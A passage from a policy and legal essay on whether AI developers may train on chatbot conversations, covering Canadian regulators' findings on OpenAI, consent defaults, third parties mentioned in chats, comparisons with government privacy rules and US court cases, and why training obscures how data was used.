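The regulators also found that training was outside users' reasonable expectations when ChatGPT launched. Many users were probably unaware of it or didn't understand what it involved, including that a human trainer might read their conversations. The regulators considered a single notice at sign-up or first use insufficient, although OpenAI could fairly object that anyone who read it should have expected training. They reasoned that one notice could not adequately explain the nature, purposes and consequences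 of such an unfamiliar practice, and that not everyone would read the longer documents behind it. Clicking past the notice was not express consent to training either, because people clicked to start using ChatGPT. It would have been express consent only if they could have refused training and still used the service.

The third part of the analysis was whether users had a choice. Since ChatGPT can answer people without training on their chats, OpenAI had to let them refuse the training. It offered an opt-out, but for a long time this was hard to find or had drawbacks.

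### ChatGPT's opt-out and the people who didn't use it

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners traced how the opt-out changed after launch.

| Date | How a user could keep chats out of training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Contact OpenAI's support service | No form or setting |
| February 2023 | Fill in an online form, which moved to a privacy portal in October | Separate from the account settings |
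| April 2023 | Use a switch in the account settings | The switch also turned off chat history |
| April 2024 | Use a switch that left chat history alone, or start a temporary chat | Training still on by default |
| April to June 2024 | Use a similar switch without having an account | Missing for a time on the mobile website, until OpenAI fixed it on 4 November 2025 |

For a year from April 2023, users who opted out of training through OpenAI's settings page had to give up a useful feature unrelated to training. The regulators called this "forced action", a deceptive design pattern in which a company makes people accept one thing to keep another. Users could also opt out by sending OpenAI a request, but that was less convenient, and most people would look on the settings page.

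The regulators thought that these drawbacks, along with users' lack of awareness, might explain why so few Canadians had opted out by October 2023. The loss of chat history may well have put people off. The missing option on phones cannot explain the figure, because that drawback affects people who use ChatGPT without an account, which OpenAI did not allow until April 2024. The figure also dates from when the account switch was six months old and at its least attractive, so it is weak evidence of what people would choose today.

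Even with a better switch, a low opt-out rate would be weak evidence of agreement, because many people leave default settings unchanged. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, and nearly everyone did when they had to tick a box to refuse. A developer that turns training on by default will probably collect chats from many people who would not have volunteered them.

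But a default of "off" doesn't show people's real preferences either. In an online experiment on organ donation reported in Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), 42 percent of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82 percent when they had to opt out, and 79 percent when they had to choose with no default. The opt-in figure greatly understated people's willingness to donate. Users might feel the same about training, and the best way to find out would be to make them choose, with neither answer selected in advance. The pop-up Anthropic used in 2025 came close, but its training switch was already on.

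Without such evidence, it makes sense to compare the mistakes each default causes. If training is on by default, a developer may train a model on the chats of someone who would have refused, and removing those chats from the model is very hard. The developer loses some chats that people would have given willingly if training is off by default. OpenAI used only a small subset of chats for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it could probably lose many and still have enough. This comparison supports keeping training off by default, unless volunteers turn out to be too few or too unlike other users.

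### Where the four regulators parted

The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI's notices were adequate. Quebec's CAI at first thought them inadequate, as its partners did. It later found that account holders and app users had given valid consent, after OpenAI pointed out that these users saw an additional window with a link to help pages. It still found a breach for people using the free website without an account, who learned about training only after OpenAI had collected their first message.

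The difference comes partly from the statutes. Proper notice was enough for the CAI, but the other three regulators also had to consider what people would reasonably expect and how sensitive the information was.

The larger disagreement was over later models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent to fine-tune future models on a subset of chats. It cited better filtering, greater public awareness, OpenAI's retirement of the older models, and OpenAI's promise to explain its practices more openly. The OPC declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but the OPC would treat the matter as settled if OpenAI kept its commitments.

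The British Columbia and Alberta regulators declined to follow. They were encouraged by the new measures but made no finding on how those measures affected chats, because they objected mainly to the web data that makes up most of the training material. For that data, they wrote that neither province's act lets a company establish consent from "shifting societal expectations about artificial intelligence" and steps to reduce the risk.

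The statutory tests interpreted in that sentence also apply to chats, which were not its subject. In British Columbia, wider awareness could help a developer meet the first half of the implicit-consent test, since a purpose may become obvious over time. It would not help with the second half, which requires the individual to have provided the information *for that purpose*. Even if the man in Montreal lived in Vancouver, he would have typed his message to get a letter, not for the developer's reuse.

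Notice-based consent looks more promising for the developer. The developer can notify chatbot users before they type anything and give them a real chance to decline, unlike people whose old forum posts end up in a training set. The question would then be whether training on the message is reasonable given its sensitivity, and the developer's argument would be weak for a message about a diagnosis.

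Quebec reached the strictest result by applying a separate rule, its off-by-default rule. OpenAI had broken this rule even with the account holders whose consent the CAI considered valid. The CAI quoted Ann Cavoukian, who developed the idea of privacy by design, for the principle behind the rule, which is that if an individual does nothing, their privacy remains intact.

A developer may therefore need different settings for the same chatbot in Montreal and Halifax. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) attributed the different conclusions to differences in the laws. That is largely right, but PIPEDA's wording left room for judgement about expectations and risk, and did not force the OPC to accept implied consent. Another commissioner could have decided that a chatbot used for medical and legal troubles still needed express consent.

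### What OpenAI promised to tell users

OpenAI maintained that it already complied with the laws in most respects, but made commitments to settle the matter. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists them with deadlines. OpenAI would publish more information about its privacy practices when the findings were published. Within three months, by early August 2026, it would also add a notice for people using the website without an account. Before they sent their first message, the notice would tell them that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information.

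OpenAI seems to have kept the first promise. According to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had published a blog post for Canadian users about training, safeguards and controls. It is less clear whether the company met the August deadline. It has to report its progress to the regulators every quarter, but that commitment doesn't require it to report to the public.

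These commitments are weaker than the regulators' recommendation of a permanent, conspicuous notice in the ChatGPT interface about the consequences of disclosing sensitive information. The new notice fixes one fault by reaching people without accounts earlier. But account holders, who had been getting a single notice at sign-up, gained only a blog post and some longer help pages, even though the regulators had found that one notice was not enough to inform people properly. Because the notices changed so little, the OPC could accept implied consent only by relying heavily on the filter and on what the public now knows.

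### Expectations that follow practice

OpenAI and other developers trained on chats before users expected it. The practice became well known, and the OPC now accepts implied consent partly because users may expect it. If users' expectations come from what companies already do, and the law relies on those expectations, a company can help make a use lawful by continuing it until people get used to it.

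Dufresne said that OpenAI's commitments would make Canadians more aware of the implications of using ChatGPT, and the OPC counted the promised blog post among its reasons for accepting the new arrangement. So OpenAI is helping to create the awareness from which the OPC infers that ChatGPT users consent. The notice to new employees in *Bernard* worked in a similar way, but a labour board had already examined that disclosure and set its limits.

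"Expect" can also mean either to predict something or to think it is justified. A tenant may expect the landlord to keep the deposit without thinking the landlord is entitled to. Greater public awareness shows at most that users predict that their conversations will be used for training. Implied consent should also require that they accept this use, and a person who knows about training but can't find the opt-out setting, or assumes that refusing is pointless, has predicted it without accepting it.

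The OPC has a reasonable defence, because any test based on expectations has to allow them to change. Otherwise, a new use could never become ordinary. People learned over time that search engines index public web pages, and few would now find that surprising. The Supreme Court of Canada has also held that statutes can apply to new technology in ways their drafters didn't foresee, and the OPC relied on that approach. Awareness was only one of the OPC's grounds. It also required a lower risk to privacy, and its finding that users must have a choice about training still stands. If OpenAI's filter stopped working or the opt-out disappeared, growing familiarity should not be enough to justify the practice.

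This answers the charge that anything widespread becomes lawful, but the factual claim still seems weakly supported. The OPC inferred users' understanding mainly from greater use. People can learn what a chatbot is good at by using it every day without learning that a contractor may read their messages. Even King and colleagues needed six documents to establish what OpenAI did with chats. A survey asking users what happens to their conversations would be far better evidence, and a regulator could require a company to produce one before the company relies on implied consent.

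A legislature could also write the rule so that drift in people's expectations matters less. British Columbia partly does this by requiring that people provide the information for the purpose in question. A legislature could also require that expectations be judged as of when the person typed the message, so that a developer couldn't use today's awareness to justify training on a chat from 2022. Neither approach would stop expectations from drifting for future chats. A separate choice about training protects people better in those chats, because it doesn't depend on a regulator's view of what they know.

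On the day the findings appeared, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called implied consent a convenient fiction that in this case "moves closer to fantasy" (Scassa, 2026, *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*). She blamed the law more than the OPC. In her view, the OPC was using implied consent as a substitute for "legitimate interests", a basis in European law that lets an organisation process data without consent, subject to explicit protections for the individual. She also valued the OPC's pragmatism, which led OpenAI to make changes and probably avoided litigation.

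Her criticism applies most strongly to web data, where the OPC accepted implied consent from people who may never have dealt with OpenAI. Chat users have at least seen a notice and can find an opt-out setting, but this difference matters less for anyone who clicked past the notice in 2023 and has not thought about it since.

Bill C-36, which the government introduced six weeks after the findings, would give developers something closer to the European approach. It would require companies to get express consent unless implied consent is appropriate given people's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the information, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*. The bill also has a legitimate-interest exception, which the law firm Baker McKenzie says would let a company use information without consent if its interest outweighs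 any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the individual and the use fits reasonable expectations. Blakes, another law firm, says the company would first have to record the interest, complete a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

A written assessment would be an improvement because a regulator could check it, whereas implied consent leaves no record that anyone agreed. But expectations matter under both routes, so the bill would keep the circularity. Scassa had criticised the similar exception in Bill C-27 for being framed around people's expectations, and thought it would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI.

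In *Murky Consent* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that most privacy consent is fictitious, whether a company infers it from silence or obtains it with a click. People face too many requests, often under pressure or manipulation, and even experts can't predict what an algorithm will do with people's data. He proposes that the law still recognize such consent, but only as a weak, restricted licence that regulators could revoke. The company would also owe people duties such as loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk.

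If Solove is right, express consent would have protected ChatGPT's users less than the findings suggest. Many would have clicked "allow" to get to the chatbot, just as they clicked "Continue". A protective default avoids this problem because people who ignore the question keep their chats out of training, and the developer has to persuade them to change that. But a developer can wear people down with repeated prompts, so the default also needs a rule against nagging.

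### People in the chat who never used the service

All of these mechanisms depend on the developer being able to ask, or at least notify, the person whose information it wants. The friend with multiple sclerosis has no account, and she may never learn that her diagnosis was in a chat.

The regulators recognized that users' chats can include other people's details, but they didn't decide what OpenAI owed those people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its western partners knew that the old filter could miss such details, but when they assessed expectations, they considered only those of users. The CAI treated chats as information that OpenAI collects directly from the person concerned, which is true of a user's own details but not those of a friend the user mentions.

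The regulators were more careful about the same problem on the web. OpenAI argued that it could reasonably assume publicly accessible information had been lawfully posted, even by a third party. The regulators disagreed because people post things about others without their knowledge. The CAI added that OpenAI should not collect information when it doubts that the person consented. The same reasoning should apply to chats, arguably with more force, because people tell a chatbot things about their friends and relatives that they would never post publicly.

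On its plain wording, British Columbia's act doesn't allow implicit consent for the friend, because she didn't provide the information and notifying the man doesn't notify her. The province's regulator rejected implicit consent for web data for the same reasons. In Quebec, a company that collects information about someone from a third party needs that person's consent unless an exception applies. PIPEDA is more flexible. Under it, the OPC accepted implied consent for web data even though future training sets would still include some information that others had posted without the person's knowledge. It reasoned that this might be a small subset and that the safeguards reduced the risk. That may be a sensible view of the risk, but it is hard to see how those people have agreed.

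When she asked the man to write to her landlord, she gave him permission to use her diagnosis in the letter, but not to consent to training on her behalf. A developer could add a term requiring users to have permission from everyone they mention, but it would know that almost nobody asks a friend before describing a quarrel with her. Some users can consent for the person they describe. In Quebec, for example, a parent consents on behalf of a child under 14, so if a mother asks about her ten-year-old's rash, she is the person whose consent the developer would need.

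A protective default keeps the friend's diagnosis out of the model only if the man leaves training off. If he turns it on, she is in the same position as before, except that he has expressly consented to the use of her medical information. Separating chats from accounts does not help her either, because she never had an account. OpenAI acts on requests to keep someone's details out of training only when it can verify whose they are, and a first name and an illness would probably not be enough.

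Under the legitimate-interest exception in Bill C-36, the developer would at least have to weigh the effect on her instead of pretending that she agreed. The developer would need to assess the effect on people outside the conversation as well as on users, and consider what those outside it would expect. Until the exception is in force, the developer's safest course is to remove whatever could identify her before training, or leave the conversation out.

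## Whether a rule for government suits a private developer

The case for binding an AI developer to a rule like section 7 rests on an analogy with government:

1. A federal institution and an AI developer both hold intimate information about people.
2. Each understands far better than those people what it can do with the information.
3. People cannot see the later uses, so they cannot object to them.
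4. Parliament dealt with these problems in government by limiting later uses to consistent ones, listed exceptions and uses with consent.
5. Nothing that separates a developer from a department calls for a different limit.
6. A developer should therefore face the same limit.

The claim about intimacy holds up well. The developer and the tax agency have some of the same facts about the woman in Halifax. Officials check a tax file and tie it to a legal identity, whereas a chat may contain fiction, guesses or somebody else's troubles. The chat is therefore less reliable than the tax file, but that doesn't make it less private.

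The second premise holds more for what a developer knows about its uses of data than for what it knows about the people in that data. A tax officer may study the woman's file to decide what she owes, while a developer that trains on filtered chats may have no employee who knows she exists. But unlike her, the developer knows what its filter misses and which model it will train next.

Later uses of personal information are probably harder to see at a company than in government. A citizen can look up a program in the government's index and ask for her file. PIPEDA also gives customers a right of access, but a copy of a user's chat history won't show whether engineers picked it for training.

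The fourth premise is accurate, but the argument still doesn't show that a developer needs this particular limit. The first three premises show only that it needs some limit. Doctors, banks and divorce lawyers also hold intimate information and know more than their clients about what happens to it, and the law restrains them mostly through duties of confidence.

The argument also depends on the government's rule being the stricter one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Government Accountability for Personal Information* (2006) reported that some experts thought the federal government held businesses to a higher standard than itself. If a legislature replaced PIPEDA's consent requirement with section 7, chatbot users could lose protection, so the rule makes sense for developers only as an addition to their existing obligations.

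### Four differences between a department and a developer

The most obvious difference is that nobody has to use a chatbot. The woman could have written to the tax agency herself or hired an accountant. The OPC's 2006 paper pointed out that citizens cannot opt out of many federal services, and argued that this gives the government a "special trust relationship" with them.

One reply to the argument that users can leave is that rival developers offer similar terms. All six companies in King and colleagues' study appeared to train on chats by default, so a user who switched between them would have gained little. Another reply is that people come to depend on a chatbot, especially if it has a record of months of their problems or their employer expects them to use it. Leaving also does nothing about chats the developer has already used, and it doesn't protect people who never joined, such as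 the friend with multiple sclerosis.

These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Most of the companies offered some way to refuse training, and a person with the right hardware can run an open-weight model at home, where no developer sees the chats. The freedom to leave also affects how freely people can consent. A taxpayer who has to file can hardly consent freely to anything the tax office wants, but a chatbot user can, provided she loses nothing by refusing. This is a reason to rely on consent more for a developer than for a government department, and to insist that users have a real choice.

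Section 7 limits departments largely because Parliament sets the purposes of their programs by statute. A company writes its own purposes, so a version of the rule for developers would need another limit, such as requiring that users be given a separate choice about training.

The state can also fine the woman, seize her wages, or prosecute and imprison her, and a mistake in a government file can deprive someone of a benefit or a vote. A developer can't punish her in these ways, but it can close her account, and training on her chat might expose her secrets.

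However, a developer's records can reach the state. Paragraphs 8(2)(e) and (f) of the Privacy Act let federal institutions give personal information to investigators, and Burman, Macklai and colleagues (2023), in *Brief on Modernising the Privacy Act*, criticised police for using such disclosures to avoid getting warrants. Courts have disagreed about whether the Act permits this. An Ontario judge held in 2006 that the Act gives certain investigators extra powers to search without a warrant, while a British Columbia judge held in 2018 that it only allows a record's keeper to hand it over when a search is already lawful. A company with millions of candid conversations is an attractive source for the same investigators. The state's power to punish is therefore a reason to control how developers disclose chats, though a weaker reason to control how they train on them.

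Finally, a developer has competitors and profits from reuse. PIPEDA's purpose clause recognises organisations' need to use personal information as well as individuals' right to privacy, and a developer that trained on fewer chats than its rivals might fall behind. A limit that binds every developer serving Canadians would reduce this risk, although companies that train only on other countries' users would keep an advantage. Profit also gives a developer a constant motive to find new uses for old chats. A government department has motives too, such as saving money and catching fraud, so the difference is one of degree.

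Given these differences, a private developer should not face exactly the same limit as a government institution. There is still a good case for limiting the purposes for which a developer may reuse conversations, but the limit should give more weight to users' choices and less to legislative authority.

### What a person can do when a department breaks the rule

If the tax office trained a model on the woman's file without authority, she could complain to the OPC. The OPC could investigate and make recommendations, but the tax office could reject them, as Canada Post initially did. She could not sue under the Privacy Act, which allows people to go to court only when they are refused access to their information. She might have a claim under the Charter or for invasion of privacy, but she would have to prove something other than a breach of the Act.

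In 2006, the OPC described its commissioner as an ombudsman with no power to make orders. It was still asking for that power in February 2026, when it listed binding orders among seven priorities for reform, according to Gowling WLG's *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*.

*Third time's the charm*, by Blakes, explains that the Commissioner cannot order a company to comply with PIPEDA either. But once the OPC has reported on a complaint, the complainant can apply to the Federal Court, which can order the company to change its practices and award damages. Bill C-36 would widen the gap between the two regimes. According to the Government of Canada (2026), a new commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the worst offences could reach $25 million or 5 percent. People could also sue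 for damages once the regulator had established a breach, as Gowling WLG notes.

A version of section 7 for developers could therefore be enforced much better than the original. The rule has a weak record in government partly because its remedies are weak, and a legislature need not copy those remedies.

### The American record-sharing cases

The US Privacy Act gives people somewhat more access to the courts than the Canadian Act does, and they have sued under it repeatedly since January 2025. It bars an agency from disclosing a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies, such as the one for compatible "routine uses".

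The fullest recent ruling on compatibility concerns SAVE, a system that agencies have long used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the change on 22 June 2026 in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The Social Security Administration had collected the data to run benefits and confirm that people were allowed to work, and she saw no connection between those purposes and checking voters. The agency had warned that its citizenship data might be out of date for other purposes.

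The government argued that it had never "collected" Social Security numbers, because it issues them, and that a routine use was anything the executive considered "necessary and proper". The judge rejected both arguments. A developer might similarly claim that it did not collect the chatbot's replies from the user because it generated them, but the reply to the Halifax woman would still contain information about her brother's illness.

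The agencies also announced the new uses too late, more than five months after they began. States ran tens of millions of voter records through the system before the June ruling, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), and some members of the groups that sued lost their voter registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as non-citizens.

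On 25 September the US Supreme Court let the system resume while the appeal continues, in a 6–3 vote reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority relied on a 1996 immigration statute that lets agencies exchange citizenship information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority thought this statute probably overrode the US Privacy Act, so it did not need to ask whether checking voters was compatible with paying pensions.

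Canada's Act has a similar gap. Paragraph 8(2)(b) permits any disclosure that another federal statute authorises, and the outcome of the customs case depended on that provision. A developer cannot pass a statute, but the closest equivalent is a term in its user agreement that permits other uses despite anything promised elsewhere. A rule for developers would have to give that term no effect.

Several other cases concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to modernise government technology. Its staff gained access to Social Security records that included medical histories and bank account numbers. A trial judge in Maryland blocked that access, but the Supreme Court suspended the order, and the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit vacated it in April 2026 in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees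 v. Social Security Administration*.

Nine of the fifteen judges agreed that the people whose data DOGE saw had probably suffered a real injury. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a patient's private journal after the psychiatrist hands it over. The janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office, but it matters which of them reads the journal. The comparison also fits a developer whose software answers a user's chat and who then gives that chat to a contractor who rates replies.

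The plaintiffs still lost the order. Heytens and two colleagues reasoned that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because a court might later award damages or make the staff destroy the data and any work derived from it. Six other judges agreed with the result in separate opinions, one of which treated the Supreme Court's suspension as by far the most important factor. After the hearing, the government admitted that DOGE had shared data through an unauthorised outside server, and that team members may have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The judges could not use those admissions because they came too late to be part of the record under review. According to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*, the Maryland judge has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her orders and has refused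 to cancel the inquiry.

Plaintiffs have struggled to get early relief elsewhere too. The Fourth Circuit declined to reconsider a ruling that lifted a block on DOGE's access to data at three other agencies (Harrison, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*). In New York, a judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' details with other agencies because the challengers had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

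The best result so far for people whose data is in the records came on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had broken the US Privacy Act by opening its databases to DOGE. She found nothing in the evidence to support the claim that a plan to modernise technology had prompted the access. By then, many of the DOGE staff had left the government and the agency had withdrawn their access, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reported that the judge had yet to decide on a remedy and that the plaintiffs were still asking for the deletion of any copies.

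A tax case went better for the challengers, at an earlier stage of litigation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people, and the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number as a ZIP code. The IRS shared 47,289 records before a judge stopped it, according to Raymond. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that a federal appeals court kept that block in place in September 2026. A court in Massachusetts had issued a separate injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*.

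The tax plaintiffs relied on section 6103 of the tax code, which sets detailed conditions for disclosing tax information and carries civil and criminal penalties. The judges could compare the IRS's actions with a list of requirements, without debating whether two purposes were compatible. A handful of cases, some still under appeal, cannot prove that specific rules always work better, but they suggest that a rule for chats should include some flat prohibitions as well as a test of consistency. They also suggest that a developer should have to announce a new use before starting it, since the copying has usually happened by the time a court rules.

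### Courts, danger and research

A developer would need exceptions too, but the list in subsection 8(2) is a poor model. It covers disclosures to members of Parliament and under agreements with foreign states, which are irrelevant to running a chatbot. Section 7 also lets an institution use information for purposes that would justify disclosing it. If a developer had the same permission, one broad exception for disclosure could allow it to train on chats. It would be safer to write each exception for a particular act and to bar the developer from training on data it keeps or shares under an exception.

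In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers suing the company for copyright infringement thought the logs might contain evidence. As a result, OpenAI had to keep chats that many users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

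No privacy rule could sensibly let a company ignore such an order, and PIPEDA already permits court-ordered disclosures. But a duty to keep the woman's deleted chat as evidence does not justify training on it. The developer should store the chat separately, tell her it has been kept if possible, and delete it when the duty ends. The episode also shows the value of short retention periods, since a court cannot order a company to preserve data it has already deleted.

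An exception for danger to life is harder to draft. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the risk was not credible and imminent enough.

A purpose limit would probably not have stopped OpenAI from making that call. PIPEDA lets a company disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, or on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime about to happen. The difficulty in June 2025 was judging the risk. A broader exception might have prompted a report, but it would also expose novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, and teenagers who say alarming things to being reported. A legislature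 could let developers report a serious and credible threat before it becomes imminent, but require them to have a person review the chat first and to record each decision. Police who request information should normally need a warrant, or the exception would create the shortcut that Burman and colleagues criticise.

PIPEDA already lets a company use personal information without consent for statistics or scholarly research only if it cannot achieve the purpose without that information, obtaining consent is impracticable, it keeps the information confidential, and it informs the OPC beforehand. A developer that can show every user a pop-up about new features would struggle to claim that asking them for consent to research is impracticable.

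Some research would still qualify. Researchers measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in crisis might need chats from users who would be unlikely to answer a request for consent. An exception could let them study those chats under supervision and publish totals. Training a product on the same chats would be a separate use, even if the research team did it.

### When the developer works for a department

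The Act sometimes applies directly, without an analogy. If the tax agency put a chatbot on its own website and the woman asked it about filing late, section 7 would apply to her message. The agency might argue that reading a sample of chats to check the answers is consistent with helping taxpayers. Letting the chatbot's supplier train a general model on the chats would be much harder to defend, because products for the supplier's other customers have no direct connection with her tax return.

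Besides the limits on purpose and further use, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires the agency's contract with the company to specify which pieces of information the company will receive, and to require confirmation of their destruction if the company has to destroy them. The company must report possible breaches promptly, help the agency answer people who ask to see their information, and accept a review of the contract at agreed intervals. The agency must show the contract to the OPC on request and publish a summary of it, unless the disclosure happens only once.

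An official who pastes the woman's file into a personal chatbot account bypasses these safeguards. The disclosure would breach the directive even if the developer never trained on the file, because there would be no contract. How well a contract protects people also depends on its wording. A clause that let the company use messages "to improve the service" would bring back the vagueness that the directive's requirement for specific purposes is meant to prevent.

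### Legitimate interests and information fiduciaries

Two other approaches start from the relationship between a person and a company. One is the legitimate-interests basis in European law. The other is the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat some digital companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer.

| Question | Rule like section 7, added to PIPEDA | Legitimate interests | Information fiduciary |
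|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show before training on a chat? | Training is part of the original purpose, is consistent with it, or has consent | Its interest is lawful, it needs the data, and users' interests do not outweigh its own | Training does not betray or harm the user |
| Can the user refuse? | Yes, if training needs consent | She can object | Not necessarily |
| Would vague terms defeat the limit? | Yes, unless training is a separate choice | Less easily, because the developer must state its interest clearly | No, the duties apply whatever the terms |
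| Does it protect someone the user mentions? | Yes, because the information is about her | Yes, with extra protection for health data | Only weakly |
| What is the main weakness? | Broad purposes and exceptions | The developer weighs its own interests first | Nobody knows exactly what loyalty requires |

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model if the developer passes a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The developer must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. It must then balance its interest against people's rights, taking into account what they would reasonably expect and any safeguards.

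Under the second step, the developer would have to explain why synthetic text or volunteers' chats would not do in place of the woman's chat. Section 7 requires no such explanation. She would also have a right to object afterwards, although under the ordinary rule she must give reasons relating to her own situation, and the developer can continue if it has compelling grounds. The Board suggested that a developer could strengthen its case by letting people opt out before training starts, without giving reasons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write an unconditional right to object into the GDPR, in an article that would also confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing AI.

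European law is stricter about information such as the friend's multiple sclerosis. A legitimate interest alone does not permit a company to process health data, so the developer would need a further ground, such as her explicit consent. The same 2025 proposal included a limited exemption for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite efforts to remove it. The exemption would help developers, since no filter catches everything, but it would weaken protection for the friend's health information, which needs it most.

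Balkin's argument in a 2016 article on information fiduciaries and the First Amendment rests on much the same premises as the analogy with government. People depend on digital companies, reveal a great deal to them and cannot see what the companies do with that information, while the companies invite their trust. Balkin concludes that the companies owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, because users expect a company to make money from their data, but the company could not use the data against them.

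A duty of loyalty suits chatbots better than most websites, since people ask chatbots for help they would otherwise seek from a professional. It would prevent some abuses that a purpose limit allows. If the developer's terms allowed advertising, section 7 might let it use the woman's tax debt to show her an expensive loan, but a duty of loyalty probably would not. It is less clear whether the duty would bar ordinary training. A developer could argue that training on a well-filtered copy of her chat does her no harm, and a judge might agree even if she would have refused.

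Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in 2019, arguing that a company's duties to its shareholders would conflict with loyalty to its users whenever its profits depend on exploiting their data. A statute could give users priority, but it would have to specify which uses are disloyal, which would largely mean writing rules about purposes and consent again. The friend in Montreal would gain less than the user because Balkin's duties arise from a relationship, and she has none with the developer. A duty of confidentiality could still cover what the man wrote about her, as a doctor's duty covers what a patient says about a relative.

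## Why a use is hard to trace once a model has learned from it

These rules, from a purpose limit to a duty of loyalty, work only if someone can find out what the developer did with a conversation. Investigators have often been able to trace how government files were used. The OPC established that the suite number on a restaurant's advertisement came from mail Canada Post had delivered, and an American court knew that the tax service had shared exactly 47,289 records with immigration officers. If Canada Post or the tax service had trained a language model on the same records, investigators would have had much less evidence to find.

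### What investigators look for in a file

Suppose an official passes the Halifax woman's tax file to a recruitment team. The file stays whole, so an investigator who finds the team's copy can compare it with the original. Moving the file usually leaves a trace, such as an access log entry or an email with an attachment. Section 9 of the Privacy Act may also require officials to record the new use. If the team then offers her a bookkeeping job, the investigator can ask why they picked her and which page of the file that reason came from.

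Officials can defeat all of this by photocopying a page without logging it, or by giving a false reason. The American government admitted only after a hearing that DOGE had shared data through an unauthorised server. But an investigator at least knows what evidence to look for, and a single copy found where it shouldn't be can prove a breach.

### What training does to one conversation

Now suppose the woman's chat about her taxes and her brother goes into a fine-tuning dataset. To reduce the model's prediction error, the training software works out, for every weight, how a small change would affect that error, a figure called the gradient. The software normally handles a batch of chats at once. It averages their gradients and moves each weight by a small fraction of the average:

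new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here B is the number of chats in the batch, g₁ is the gradient from the first chat, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most developers also carry over part of earlier steps into each new one, which mixes the chats further.

Suppose training adjusts a single weight using a batch of four chats. If the woman's chat has a gradient of 0.6 and the others have −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.002. The software keeps the new weight and normally discards the four gradients. Someone who knew that the weight had fallen by 0.002 could not work out how much her chat contributed, because countless other sets of four numbers have the same average. Someone who has only the finished model doesn't even know the size of that change, because later batches have moved the weight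 again, perhaps thousands of times.

The developer can't simply subtract her chat's effect afterwards either. Without her chat, the other three would have lowered the weight by only about 0.0007. The software would then have calculated the next batch's gradients from a slightly different starting point, and so on until training ended. Her chat therefore slightly changed what the model learned from every later chat, which is a large part of why unlearning is difficult.

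After training, the model contains no passages that an investigator can compare with the original conversations, except any it has memorised. The training dataset is much better evidence, but the developer can delete it and keep everything the model learned from it.

A developer can log the day its engineers added a user's chat to the training dataset, but it has no comparable event to log afterwards, because every reply to every user draws on what the model learned. Producing a reply involves a large share of the model's weights, so the chat may contribute slightly to a stranger's recipe or a programmer's code.

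Linking a decision to the record is even harder. If a landlord asks the chatbot to rank applicants for a flat and it puts someone last, the landlord can't identify a chat that produced the ranking. To find out whether the woman's chat affected the ranking, the developer would have to train a second model without it and compare the two. Even then, random differences between training runs, such as the order of the chats, would probably hide the effect of one conversation.

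### Memorised text, inferred facts and general skill

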